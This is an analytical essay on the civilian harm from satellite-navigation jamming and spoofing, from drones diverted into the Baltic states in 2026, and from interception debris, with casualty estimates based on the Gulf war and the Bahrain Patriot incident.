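Ships use satellite navigation to plot their position on an electronic chart and broadcast it to other vessels. Crews can also navigate by radar, depth soundings and sight, so interference becomes dangerous mainly when they trust the chart in narrow or shallow water.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Its broadcast position had been jumping about beforehand, and the ship-tracking company Windward blamed GPS interference. The jumps are strong evidence that the ship's receivers were giving wrong positions. Interference probably caused the grounding, but proving it would take the ship's records of what the crew was steering by. It is less clear who was transmitting, or whether the target was a drone.

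Interference played a smaller and less certain part in the collision of two oil tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Both caught fire, and the Emirati coast guard evacuated the Adalynn's 24 crew. Israel and Iran were at war, and interference was affecting hundreds of ships a day in the region. Two days earlier, the Front Eagle had broadcast a position on land in Iran. But the UAE's energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the ships. Crews avoid collisions mainly by using radar and keeping a lookout, neither of which needs satellites. Interference may have distracted or confused a crew, but there is no strong evidence that it caused the collision.

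During the 2026 war in the Gulf, more than 1,100 vessels reported GPS interference within 24 hours, according to RTÉ. So many reports leave little doubt that interference caused the wrong positions, but they aren't evidence that any ship was harmed. The Strait of Hormuz is just under 40 km wide at its narrowest, so a transmitter on a 30-metre mast on either shore can cover the whole crossing. Both Iran and the countries defending themselves against its drones had reason to interfere with GPS.

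### Phones, tractors and clocks

Hills and buildings shield receivers on the ground from distant transmitters. The Latvian interference, for example, affects aircraft, but BB.LV says it does not affect drivers' phones. Most of the disruption on the ground therefore happens near the transmitter, often to the people the transmitter is supposed to protect.

Israel is the clearest case. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, its military interfered with GPS to counter drones and missiles, and acknowledged doing so. In April 2024, as Israel expected an Iranian attack, phones in Tel Aviv showed their location as Beirut, and navigation and delivery apps stopped working properly. The military told residents to set their location manually in its emergency app, which uses location to decide which alerts to send. Someone whose phone showed a false position could otherwise have missed a warning,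 as people have during Russia's mobile shutdowns.

Some taxi drivers' phones in Beirut showed them in Gaza. In 2024, Humphreys' laboratory traced spoofing in the area to an air base in northern Israel, so Israeli interference almost certainly explains the false positions. Phones can partly compensate by using nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, but not every app does so.

Tractors that steer themselves along crop rows need a position accurate to a few centimetres, so interference far too weak to affect a driver's map can stop them. Farmers in Ukraine have reported losing guidance, and jamming is the obvious explanation near the front. Their losses from it are hard to estimate because some also lost fuel, labour and fields to the war. A solar storm caused similar problems in May 2024, when it disturbed satellite signals during planting season in the American Midwest and many farmers had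 to stop work until it passed.

Mobile networks, power grids and stock exchanges use satellite navigation signals to synchronise their clocks. In many 5G networks, neighbouring masts share one frequency for sending and receiving, and they interfere with each other if their clocks differ by more than a few microseconds. In January 2016, a fault in GPS itself made some satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 microseconds. Telecoms equipment raised alarms for hours, and some digital radio broadcasts in Britain failed.

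That episode proves that a timing error can disrupt networks, but not that drone defences have done so on a large scale. Most critical sites have backup clocks that keep good time for hours or days, so they are better protected against a short burst of jamming than against a transmitter that runs for weeks. EASA warns that ground systems for air traffic control are exposed if satellites are their main source of time. Polskie Radio reports that, according to Swedish officials, interference also affects the positioning of sensors connected to critical infrastructure.

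### Telling drone defence from harassment

The purpose of interference matters to the break-even test because a transmitter that stops no drones has no benefit to offset the harm it causes. Passengers face the same risk whatever the purpose, so evidence of purpose has to come from where, when and how the transmitter operates.

The location of interference is often enough to identify it as defensive. EASA's November list includes Novosibirsk and Yekaterinburg, deep inside Russia, where interference falls largely on Russian flights. A government has little reason to disrupt its own airlines, but Ukrainian drones now fly very long distances to reach Russian factories and refineries.

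The six governments found interference mainly around the band that most civil aircraft use, but also in other GPS and Galileo bands. Most airliners don't use those other bands, so jamming them would do little more to disrupt airlines, but it could disrupt a drone with a more advanced receiver. This suggests that at least some of the transmitters have a military purpose, though the target could also be NATO aircraft or guided weapons.

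The Baltic interference is harder to interpret. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Humphreys argued that interference from Kaliningrad or near the Estonian border is more likely to be offensive because those places are far from the front, and that some of the techniques seem specially designed to disrupt Western aviation. The argument from distance is weaker now that Ukraine regularly attacks the St Petersburg area, but it still has some force for Kaliningrad and for the early years. Latvia's reports of interference rose from 26 in 2022 to 342 in 2023, before Ukraine began striking ports near St Petersburg in January 2024.

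Timing would be a better test of the interference's purpose. A transmitter used against drones should be most active when drones are in the air, so researchers could compare hourly interference with drone alerts in the same Russian region. ICAO found in September 2025 that the interference was continuing "without interruption", which could mean that it is harassment or that a defender leaves the transmitter on to be safe. Latvia's count then fell slightly in early 2026 while Ukrainian attacks in the area were frequent, which is mild evidence against a purely defensive purpose. But the fall is small, and airlines may have reported less.

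Russia could have helped its case by explaining what the transmitters are for, or by using them only when under attack. But it did not reply to ICAO's July 2025 request to say what action it had taken, and ICAO's governing council then declared the interference an infraction of the main aviation treaty. Most likely, Russian forces in the Baltic region transmit for several military reasons, including drone defence, and accept or sometimes welcome the effect on neighbouring countries.

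### Remedies

The most useful backup for airliners is the ground beacons already in place. An aircraft measures its distance from a beacon by sending a pulse and timing the reply, and two such distances give a position. The signal from a 1,000-watt beacon 100 km away arrives at about −72 dBm, more than 300,000 times stronger than a GPS signal, so a jammer has to be much closer or more powerful to drown it out. Instrument landing systems provide the precise guidance that crews need near the runway.

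Some areas have few beacons, and in very severe cases interference has hampered the flights that calibrate them. European rules were also designed to move aviation away from beacons. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), from EASA and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, proposes to change rules that restrict conventional procedures, including basic instrument landings. This work is due to finish before 2030. Neither the beacons nor the rule changes help ships or phones.

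Inertial navigation works without any outside signal, so nobody can jam it. A typical airliner's system drifts by a kilometre or two an hour, which is accurate enough to cruise through half an hour of jamming but not to land in fog. It is less reliable against spoofing on aircraft that blend satellite and inertial positions, because a false signal can corrupt the combined position. A better design also keeps a separate inertial position and warns the crew if it differs from the combined one. Unlike satellite navigation, an inertial system doesn't provide the time.

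Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has offered signed signals since July 2025. The satellite attaches a cryptographic tag to its navigation data, and a receiver with the right software can check that the data came from Galileo. This makes forgery much harder, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Signing also doesn't prevent jamming. Airliners can't yet benefit because their certified receivers don't check the tags. European states have asked ICAO to promote authenticated signals and the use of military technology in civil avionics.

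Multi-element antennas, which some Russian Gerans already carry, would help against jamming. As of early 2026, the industry's standards body had only just begun to evaluate them for civil aviation, according to the European plan. Humphreys blames slow certification in the United States for leaving aircraft with receiver technology more than a decade old. Caution makes sense for equipment that must not fail, but it has left some cheap attack drones better protected against jamming than many airliners.

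EASA and EUROCONTROL assume that interference will continue and aim to contain the threat for at least three years. Their plan schedules common radio phrases and monitoring tools for 2026, guidance on national contingency plans for 2027, and simulators that can reproduce interference for 2028. Another target for 2028 is for aircraft to regain satellite navigation after leaving an affected area. This could be the most valuable item in the plan, because a jammer would then affect a flight only within the jammed area, not for several hundred kilometres afterwards. Most of the equipment that better resists interference is due after 2030. When the two organisations released the plan in March, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said that "more needs to be done" than raising pilots' awareness (EASA, 2026).

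Defenders can reduce the harm much sooner by transmitting only during an alert and telling controllers about it, which, as with radio jammers, would spare most flights. In New Mexico the military stopped jamming within about two minutes of the supervisor's call, but controllers had let six minutes pass between the first request and the end of the jamming. They then allowed it to resume while the aircraft was still in the air. A safer rule would keep the transmitter off until every aircraft that has reported trouble has landed or left the area, unless an attack is under way. A country at peace can follow that rule with almost no drawback. During nightly mass attacks the rule would leave gaps in the defence, and closing the airspace is then the safer way to protect passengers.

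## Drones diverted into other countries

Jamming and spoofing can also harm people by diverting drones. A missile that hits a drone ends its flight, but interference with satellite navigation leaves it flying with fuel and a live warhead, and nobody controls where it comes down. Between March and November 2026, dozens of Ukrainian drones bound for Russian targets strayed into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, most of them probably because of Russian interference.

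### Why the danger moves

A jammed drone navigates by its inertial sensors, whose errors build up. If its heading is wrong by three degrees, it will be 5 km off course after 100 km and 16 km off after 300 km. Spoofing can push it much further off course because the autopilot corrects an error that doesn't exist. If the false position is 50 km east of the real one, the drone flies west until the false position is back on the planned route, which leaves the drone 50 km west of the route.

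Neither method affects the warhead. A drone that has missed its target flies on until it hits something or runs out of fuel. A Shahed flies at 180 km/h, so it can travel another 360 km on two hours of fuel.

In the break-even condition, d for a diverted drone is the harm it does wherever it lands. Diversion therefore reduces harm only if that place is emptier than the target, which is nearly always true of forest or farmland but may not be true of a city. The defender of a port gets the whole benefit, while the people under the drone's new path may live in another country.

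### From March to December 2026

Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russia's Baltic ports in 2026. These ports handle nearly 40% of Russia's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The flight path to the two main oil terminals, Primorsk and Ust-Luga, runs close to NATO's borders (Hallam, *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, 2026). Ust-Luga is about 30 km from Estonia.

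On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed and exploded near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT (2026). Army radar had not detected it. Two days later one drone came down in Latvia's Krāslava district and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia without interrupting the electricity supply. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, suggests that both may have been heading for Ust-Luga, a port less than 50 km from Auvere.

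Two more drones came down in south-eastern Finland on 29 March, one with an unexploded warhead that the authorities had to detonate. Ukraine apologised. On 31 March two fell in Estonia, and at about the same time Finnish border guards found one on a frozen lake.

On 7 May two drones entered Latvia from Russia. One exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, nearly 50 km from the border, and damaged four empty tanks, according to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear and chaos along NATO’s Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). Prime Minister Evika Siliņa blamed Defence Minister Andris Sprūds for deploying anti-drone systems too slowly, and Sprūds resigned on 10 May. Siliņa then lost her majority in parliament when a coalition partner left, and she resigned on 14 May.

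The three Baltic states have no fighter aircraft, so other NATO members take turns patrolling their airspace. On 19 May this mission shot down a drone for the first time. The drone crossed from Russia into south-eastern Estonia at about noon, and a Romanian F-16 on a training flight destroyed it with a single missile at 12:14. NATO told Reuters that the mission, which began in 2004, had never before fired a missile in the alliance's defence.

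The next day Lithuania issued its first red alert over a drone near the Belarusian border. It suspended flights at Vilnius airport, stopped trains and told schools to take children to shelters, and members of parliament went underground. On 23 May a drone exploded as it hit Lake Drīdzis in Latvia. Military sensors had not detected it, so nobody nearby received a warning.

A French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June, the NATO mission's first shootdown there, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia* (2026). An Italian Eurofighter shot down another on 14 August, according to Connor's *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia* (2026). Reuters reports that the second drone later proved to be Ukrainian.

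The longest detour was on the night of 10–11 November. A drone probably entered Lithuania from Belarus near Druskininkai, may have flown briefly through Poland, and then headed north through Kaunas County and out near Pasvalys, according to Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026). The drone that reached Krabi in Estonia after crossing Lithuania and Latvia was very probably the same one. Krabi is more than 400 km from Druskininkai in a straight line. One air alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. NATO jets tried twice to shoot the drone down and failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). The head of Lithuania's crisis centre said poor weather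 and the risk of firing may have been the reasons.

Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that Latvia launched an interceptor drone against another intruder on 27 November. The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military did not say whether it had destroyed anything.

Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that by the end of November 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days and six had fallen in the country, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Estonia issued alerts in all but three cases. Alarms have also hurt tourism, and Reuters reported that by June tourists were cancelling visits to Latvia's border region.

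At least 15 stray Ukrainian drones came down in the four countries in 2026 without anyone shooting at them, and none appears to have hurt anyone. With so few crashes, the chance that the next one injures someone could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

### Who gets the blame

Baltic governments mostly blame Russia. After the Rēzekne explosion, according to Meduza, Latvia's foreign ministry summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires, even though the drones were Ukrainian, and said Moscow was endangering the whole region by continuing the war. This argument rests on Russia's responsibility for the war, so it holds whether or not Russia meant the drones to cross the border. It is weaker as a complaint about jamming, since any country under nightly attack would probably jam too.

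Ukraine chooses the routes, and it knows that Russia will interfere with navigation along them. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies drones close to the Baltic border because Russia is reluctant to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said its routes minimize the threat to its Baltic allies. The claim rests on one anonymous source, but the incentive is real, because a drone is safer where defenders hesitate to shoot. Estonian officials, who support the attacks, have told Kyiv that they expect better control.

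Russia has accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace, but they and Ukraine deny it. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an article from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls the accusation implausible because NATO members could not make such an arrangement without the alliance's consent. The surviving parts of drones found in Estonia have not contradicted Ukraine's statement that it did not plan routes through the country.

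Critics at home blame the Baltic governments for weak air defence, and they have a point about detection. Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and OSW noted in March that the Latvian armed forces were testing counter-drone systems but had none in service. Demands to shoot drones down are harder to justify. Herem said that keeping Estonia's weapons ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year, and most of the intruders left within minutes. A drone flying at 180 km/h reaches Rēzekne from the border in about 16 minutes, and in that time someone has to identify it and find a safe place to bring it down.

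### Did Russia steer them on purpose?

Ukraine says that Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into NATO countries. Heorhii Tykhyi, a foreign ministry spokesman, told Reuters that Ukraine has intelligence to support this. *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace. What Can be Done?* (2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes the diversions as a strategy to make Baltic voters doubt their governments and their support for Ukraine. Russia does benefit, since a few stray drones helped bring down the Latvian government. Redirection is also physically possible, because a transmitter that gives every receiver in the area a position too far east would push all the drones west, towards the Baltic states.

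But a motive and a method don't prove that Russia diverted the drones deliberately. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung considers that claim likely exaggerated and thinks navigation errors explain most cases. Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said in August that the wreckage examined so far came from Ukrainian drones that Russian electronic warfare had pushed off course, and that there was no evidence Russia had sent them on purpose, according to European Pravda's *Lithuanian defence minister does not believe Russian drone incursions were deliberate provocation* (2026). He did not rule out a future staged provocation.

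The small share of drones that crossed into Estonia also suggests that they drifted there rather than being sent deliberately. Herem said that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than one in 50 crossed the border. A deliberate campaign could be small, but the drones' paths look haphazard too. The Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* describes a September night when one drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva and then turned back to Russia, while another crossed the border half an hour later.

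Steering a drone into a chosen building would be much harder than pushing drones west. The operator would have to track one drone and keep adjusting its false position for the rest of the flight, and Ukrainian software might detect that this position disagreed with the inertial sensors. Russia is therefore very unlikely to have chosen the Rēzekne depot. The most likely explanation is that Russian forces interfere with navigation to protect their ports and care little about where the drones go. In some cases, interference may not be the cause. Herem listed mistakes in setting the route among the possible explanations, and Estonia has no explanation for the drone at Krabi.

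The drones' own records may hold better evidence of whether the diversions were deliberate. Accidental diversion should scatter drones in all directions, including deeper into Russia, while deliberate diversion should consistently send them towards NATO territory. Ukraine has flight data for at least some of the drones that never reached the Baltic states. Lithuanian investigators already examine the software in the wrecks they find and check the results with Ukraine.

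### Russian drones and Ukrainian interference

Ukrainian defences send Russian drones astray in the same way. A Russian Shahed that crashed in Latvia in September 2024 was probably bound for Ukraine, according to OSW. In July 2025 two Russian drones entered Lithuania from Belarus. One was a Gerbera, a light decoy drone that Russia sometimes fits with explosives. It flew more than 100 km through the country and crashed at a training area near a NATO battalion, according to LRT (2025). It was carrying 2 kg of explosives and was not found for five days.

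Lithuanian military officials attribute both flights to Ukrainian electronic warfare. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian drone that crashed in Lithuania in late July* (2025), the news site Delfi later reported that Russia or Belarus had deliberately launched the armed drone at Lithuania, and that it carried a modern computer and a SIM card. The equipment is poor evidence of intent, because Russian drones on ordinary raids against Ukraine also carry SIM cards.

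On 15 September 2026 a NATO jet shot down a drone near Kaunas, the first over Lithuania. President Gitanas Nausėda said it was most likely a Russian drone that Ukrainian electronic warfare had diverted (The Moscow Times, *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine*, 2026). On 1 November a drone, probably a Russian Geran, crossed into Latvia and back (EconoTimes, *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian*, 2026).

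Belarus, Russia's ally, gets many of these strays because it borders northern Ukraine. According to its chief of staff, Belarusian forces shot down drones that had lost their way because both sides were jamming. This happened in September 2025, on the night more than 20 Russian drones entered Poland. The Polish government considers that incursion deliberate, and so many drones in one night are harder to explain by drift than a single Gerbera.

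Nobody seriously suggests that Ukraine aims Russian drones at Lithuania, so armed drones can fly deep into a neighbouring country without anyone intending it. This doesn't clear Russia of sending drones across borders deliberately, because its motives are different.

### Making diversion less likely

Ukraine could plan routes further from the border. If sideways errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 km (an invented figure), a route 47 km from the border would send about 1% of drones across it, and a route 60 km away about 0.13%. The real gain would be smaller, because spoofing occasionally causes very large errors and the last part of any route to Ust-Luga is within 60 km of Estonia. If the Swedish source is right, Ukraine would also lose more drones to Russian fire by flying further east.

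A self-destruct device could limit the harm from a stray drone, but the drone has to detect that it is lost. A trigger based on satellite position can fail under spoofing, because the false position may lie exactly on the planned route. A timer doesn't depend on position. For example, a drone due at its target after six hours could disarm its warhead after seven, but this would not protect people it hit before then. Disarming the warhead is safer for people below than exploding the drone in mid-air over an unknown place. However, Ukraine has a reason to prefer an explosion, which leaves Russia less to study if the drone comes down in Russia. The drones that blew up in Lithuania, in Rēzekne and in Lake Drīdzis either had no disarming device or had one that did not work in time.

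Drones that navigate by camera are harder to divert, but cloud, darkness or open water can leave them with little to match against their stored images.

Warnings between states are cheaper and could start at once. Ukraine could tell its neighbours when a large attack is heading north without naming the targets, though this information could leak. Even hostile governments can share warnings. Belarus warned Poland about approaching drones in September 2025, as Poland's top general confirmed. In one 2026 incident, Estonia sent its first alert before any drone had crossed the border, according to Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach*.

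Warning people after a drone crosses the border depends on tracking it, so low-altitude sensors are probably a better first purchase for the Baltic states than more missiles. Herem wants more radar and acoustic sensors for Estonia, and says Latvia already has a somewhat better picture of its airspace. Lithuania allocated €500 million in 2025 to improve detection, especially at low altitude, but the work is due to run until 2030.

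## Missiles and guns: debris, misses and aircraft hit by mistake

Shooting a drone down stops it from straying into another country, but its wreckage and any missiles or shells that miss fall on whatever lies below. By the ceasefire of 8 April 2026, air defences in the United Arab Emirates had engaged more than 2,800 Iranian drones and missiles, and falling debris had killed about eight civilians there. A mistake over an air route can kill many more people. In December 2024 a Russian crew firing at Ukrainian drones near Grozny damaged an airliner, and 38 people died.

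### What comes down

A hit on a 200 kg Shahed may set off its warhead in the air, which leaves mostly small pieces. If the hit only breaks a wing or stops the engine, the drone falls with its fuel and a live warhead. The fuel can start a fire even if the warhead doesn't explode.

The defender's weapon adds to the debris. The American Patriot system fires two main types of missile, the PAC-2, which explodes near its target and throws out steel fragments, and the PAC-3, which rams it. According to *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026), the PAC-2 carries 592 kg of propellant and an 84 kg warhead. The missile weighs about 900 kg at launch, so roughly 300 kg, including the warhead, is left after a full burn. If the missile misses and its self-destruct fails, all of that lands together.

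How hard a piece lands depends on its weight and shape. A falling object stops accelerating when the drag of the air equals its weight, and its energy is then

E = m²·g / (ρ·C·A)

Here m is the mass of the falling piece, g is 9.81 m/s², ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), C is a drag coefficient, often near 1, and A is the area the piece presents to the air. A flat 1 kg panel with an area of a quarter of a square metre lands at 8 metres per second with about 33 joules of energy. A 15 kg engine with an area of a tenth of a square metre lands with about 18,000 joules. For compact pieces of the same material, doubling the mass multiplies the energy by about 2.5.

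NATO treats an impact of 79 joules or more as hazardous when it sets safe distances around ammunition stores. Van der Voort, van der Pol and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the NATO 79J hazardous fragment*, trace the figure to 1906 and 1907. At the time, German artillery officers considered it enough to put a soldier out of action, and a French colonel published experiments in which he shot horses and human corpses. A steel fragment in free fall reaches 79 joules if it weighs at least 50 grams.

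Whether an impact at the 79-joule threshold kills depends partly on where it lands. In the injury model that van der Voort and colleagues recommend, a blow of that energy kills 20% of people hit on the head but only 0.01% of those hit on a limb. The average over the whole body is 2.8%, and it rises to 37% at 300 joules, which a compact piece of steel reaches if it weighs about 136 grams. Small fragments that pierce the skin can kill with less than 79 joules, but they slow down quickly, so they are dangerous mostly near the explosion.

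Guns drop less metal than missiles, but every round that misses falls to the ground. A 30 mm shell weighs about 350 grams and lands with more than 1,000 joules if it comes down whole. Many modern shells destroy themselves in flight to prevent this. A rifle bullet that falls straight down lands with only tens of joules, but one fired at a low angle keeps much of its forward speed, and crews have to fire at low angles to hit low-flying drones.

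Heavy pieces land close to the interception. If a missile breaks up a Shahed at 1,000 metres, the engine hits the ground after about 24 seconds, roughly 300 metres further along the drone's path in still air. A light panel takes two minutes to fall, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries it more than a kilometre. People farther away are therefore likely to find wreckage, but most of it will be too light to kill.

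### An estimate for one interception

Expected deaths equal the number of pieces, times the area each one endangers, times the chance that it kills someone in that area, times the number of people in the open per square metre. The product of the first three factors is a lethal area. The table applies this calculation to a missile that hits a Shahed over a city. The body area of 0.56 m² and the 37% come from van der Voort and colleagues, and the other inputs are assumptions.

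| What falls | Number | Area each endangers | Chance that it kills | Lethal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel fragments of about 136 g | 200 | 0.56 m² (one person's body) | 37% | 41 m² |
| Heavy parts, such as the engine and sections of the missile | 10 | 3 m² | 100% | 30 m² |
| The drone's warhead, if it is still live | 1 | 1,260 m² (a 20-metre radius) | 20% (the chance that it explodes on the ground) | 252 m² |
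| Total | | | | 323 m² |

If the city has 5,000 people per square kilometre and 5% of them are outdoors, there are 0.00025 people in the open per square metre. The interception then kills 0.08 people on average, or one for every 12 interceptions. If a siren sends nine in ten of the people outside indoors, the rate falls to one death per 120 interceptions.

The warhead accounts for more than three-quarters of the lethal area, so the danger to people below depends mainly on whether it explodes in the air, on the ground or not at all. A missile that sets it off in the air may therefore be safer than a gun that brings the drone down intact, even though the missile drops far more metal.

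The estimate is rough in other ways too. A standing person presents much less than 0.56 m² to something falling from above, but the head makes up a larger share of that area. The estimate also treats people indoors as perfectly safe, although a roof that stops a 136-gram fragment won't stop an engine.

### What happened in the Emirates

The war in the Gulf gives the best available check. On the day the ceasefire began, the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026) reported that the country's defences had engaged 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, and that the attacks had killed 13 people and injured 224. That is one death per 217 engagements. Six days earlier the rate was one per 210, based on the figures in Nukta's *UAE intercepts Iranian missiles and drones in deadly attacks* (2026).

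Some of the 13 did not die from debris. Two members of the armed forces died in a helicopter crash, and a Moroccan contractor working for the military died in Bahrain. Of the other ten, all civilians, two seem to have died in direct hits. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a drone struck Abu Dhabi's airport and killed Diwas Shrestha, a Nepali security guard, and a missile hit a car in Abu Dhabi and killed a Palestinian man.

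Debris probably killed the other eight. On the first day of the war, debris killed Mureed Zaman, a Pakistani labourer and driver, in a residential part of Abu Dhabi. The same day in Ajman, apparent debris pierced the cab of a water truck and killed Saleh Ahmed, a Bangladeshi, his son told Human Rights Watch. On 7 March, debris fell on a car in Dubai and killed the driver, Muzaffar Ali Ghulam, a 27-year-old Pakistani. Airwars (2026) could not establish whether that debris came from the incoming weapon or the interceptor.

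Ismail Salim Khan, the cable worker who didn't reach the shelter, died on 17 March. On 26 March, debris from a ballistic missile killed an Indian and a Pakistani on Sweihan Street in Abu Dhabi. Airwars notes that it also damaged several vehicles. On 1 April, drone wreckage killed a Bangladeshi on a farm in Fujairah, according to MEED. An Egyptian died at the Habshan gas plant on 3 April.

Eight deaths in 2,819 engagements is about one per 350, or 0.003 per engagement. With so few deaths, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 820 to one per 180. The invented airport example assumed 0.02 deaths per interception, which is about seven times too high for the Emirates.

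Intercepting ballistic missiles was much more dangerous than intercepting drones. At least four of the eight deaths followed missile interceptions and at least one followed a drone interception; the type of weapon is unclear for the other three. That gives one death per 77 to 134 ballistic missiles and one per 560 to 2,260 drones. The difference makes sense, because a ballistic missile is far heavier and its pieces are still moving very fast when they reach the ground. Applying the combined rate to a defence against drones alone would probably overstate the harm.

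A more serious weakness is that nobody has published where the interceptions took place. Many were probably over the sea or the desert, where debris is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the death rate per interception must be higher over a city than nationally. The estimate of one death per 120 interceptions over a warned city would fit the drone figures if between 5% and 22% of the drones came down over such cities. That range is plausible, but so are other combinations of assumptions, so the comparison does not confirm the estimate.

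WAM's count of drones "engaged" may include some that the defenders fired at and missed. The government supplied most of the descriptions of how people died, so some of the "debris" deaths may have been direct hits. If Shrestha and the Palestinian man also died from debris, as some accounts suggest for the airport, the rate rises only to one per 280.

The rate also needs comparing with h, the harm from a drone that gets through. Kiprinform's *Gulf states report Iranian missile and drone attacks* (2026) lists 1,440 drones detected over the Emirates by 9 March. Defenders intercepted 1,359 of them, and the other 81 fell on Emirati territory. Only Shrestha's death in that period appears to have come from a direct drone hit, so h was about 0.012 deaths per drone. At most two people had died from the debris of intercepted drones, so d was at most 0.0015. Interception therefore reduced the danger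 per drone at least eightfold, although a single death is weak evidence for h.

The value of h is surprisingly low for a drone with a warhead of up to 90 kg, partly because Iran aimed many of its drones at refineries, ports and airports. ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) counted 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in the Gulf between February and July. More than 70% caused damage or a fire at the target, but only 25 of the attacks killed or injured anyone. On 4 March, eight drones fell inside the Emirates and the authorities reported no damage, according to Long War Journal's *Iran targets US bases, diplomatic missions, and oil infrastructure in Arab countries* (2026). Most of the benefit of stopping a drone in the Gulf was therefore probably economic.

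Debris also killed people in other Gulf states. In Kuwait City, debris from an intercepted missile killed a young Iranian girl in the Qadsiya district. A rate is much harder to work out for Ukraine and Russia. Kyiv faces far more drones, and its officials often learn only after an investigation whether a drone, its wreckage or a Ukrainian missile hit a building. Russian governors routinely attribute refinery fires to falling debris. If that were always true, Russian air defence would be hitting nearly every drone just above its target, which is hard to believe. Using their statements would therefore make d much too high.

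A peacetime standard would rule out most of these interceptions. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria for National Test Ranges* (2002) limits the risk to the public from American missile tests to 0.00003 expected deaths per test. The Emirati rate is about 95 times that. A test with a lethal area of 323 m² would meet the limit only if there was at most one person in the open per 11 square kilometres. A police force would need good evidence that a suspicious drone was about to kill someone before firing a missile at it over a city at peace.

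### Bahrain, 9 March 2026

Before dawn on 9 March, an explosion in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra, injured 32 people, four of them critically. The youngest was two months old, according to Airwars (2026). Bahrain and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, blamed an Iranian drone. Central Command called reports of a failed Patriot a "LIE".

Lewis and two colleagues at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California then examined a video filmed near a Patriot battery at Riffa, about seven kilometres away. It shows one missile's trail climbing steeply and a second missile flying much lower. The second disappears behind a building, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later.

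They used the building to estimate the missile's height. The building's roof was about 6 metres above the camera and 170 metres away, so the line of sight over it rose 6 metres for every 170. The missile was 5.4 to 6.1 km away when it vanished, depending on which launcher had fired it. At that distance the line of sight was 190 to 215 metres above the camera. The camera was about 40 metres above the sea, so the missile was roughly 240 metres above the sea when it disappeared, and it was probably descending.

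They also checked whether it could have reached Mahazza by the time of the flash. At their estimated speed of 1.1 to 1.3 km per second, it would have flown another 1.4 to 1.7 km from the point where it vanished. The damaged streets were 1.7 km beyond that point if the westernmost launcher fired it, which fits well, but only 1 km beyond if the easternmost did. The speed is a rough estimate, so the mismatch doesn't rule out the eastern launcher.

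The damage suggests an explosion in the air. Damage extended over several streets and satellite images showed no crater, whereas a Shahed normally explodes on impact. A house about 120 metres further along the missile's path had holes that look like those made by a fragmentation warhead. The size of the blast does not help distinguish between the two explanations, because the PAC-2 carries about 50 kg of explosive and Lewis and colleagues say the Shahed has a 50 kg warhead.

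They also argue that the battery was American. It had been at Riffa since at least 2009, while Bahrain received its own Patriots only in 2024 and keeps them at sites with paved roads and permanent buildings.

Their preferred explanation is that the battery fired two missiles at one target, as Patriot crews did elsewhere in the war, and that the second malfunctioned. They also consider that the missile may have hit a real drone at low altitude, chased a false radar echo, or missed a drone that then exploded by itself over the same houses. The last possibility would require an unlikely coincidence, since the fragments continued along the missile's path.

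On 21 March Bahrain changed its account. A government spokesperson said that a Patriot had intercepted an Iranian drone above Sitra, and that if the drone had reached the houses "it would have resulted in significant loss of life" (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident*). Both sides now agree that a Patriot exploded over the neighbourhood.

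It is still unclear whether there was a drone. Lewis and colleagues rely heavily on the absence of drone wreckage, but Airwars notes that no public images of missile fragments have turned up either, which weakens that evidence. The steep trail of the first missile and the low path of the second still suggest a malfunction. Bahrain could settle the question by publishing what its clean-up crews collected, and the fact that it hasn't is mild evidence against its account.

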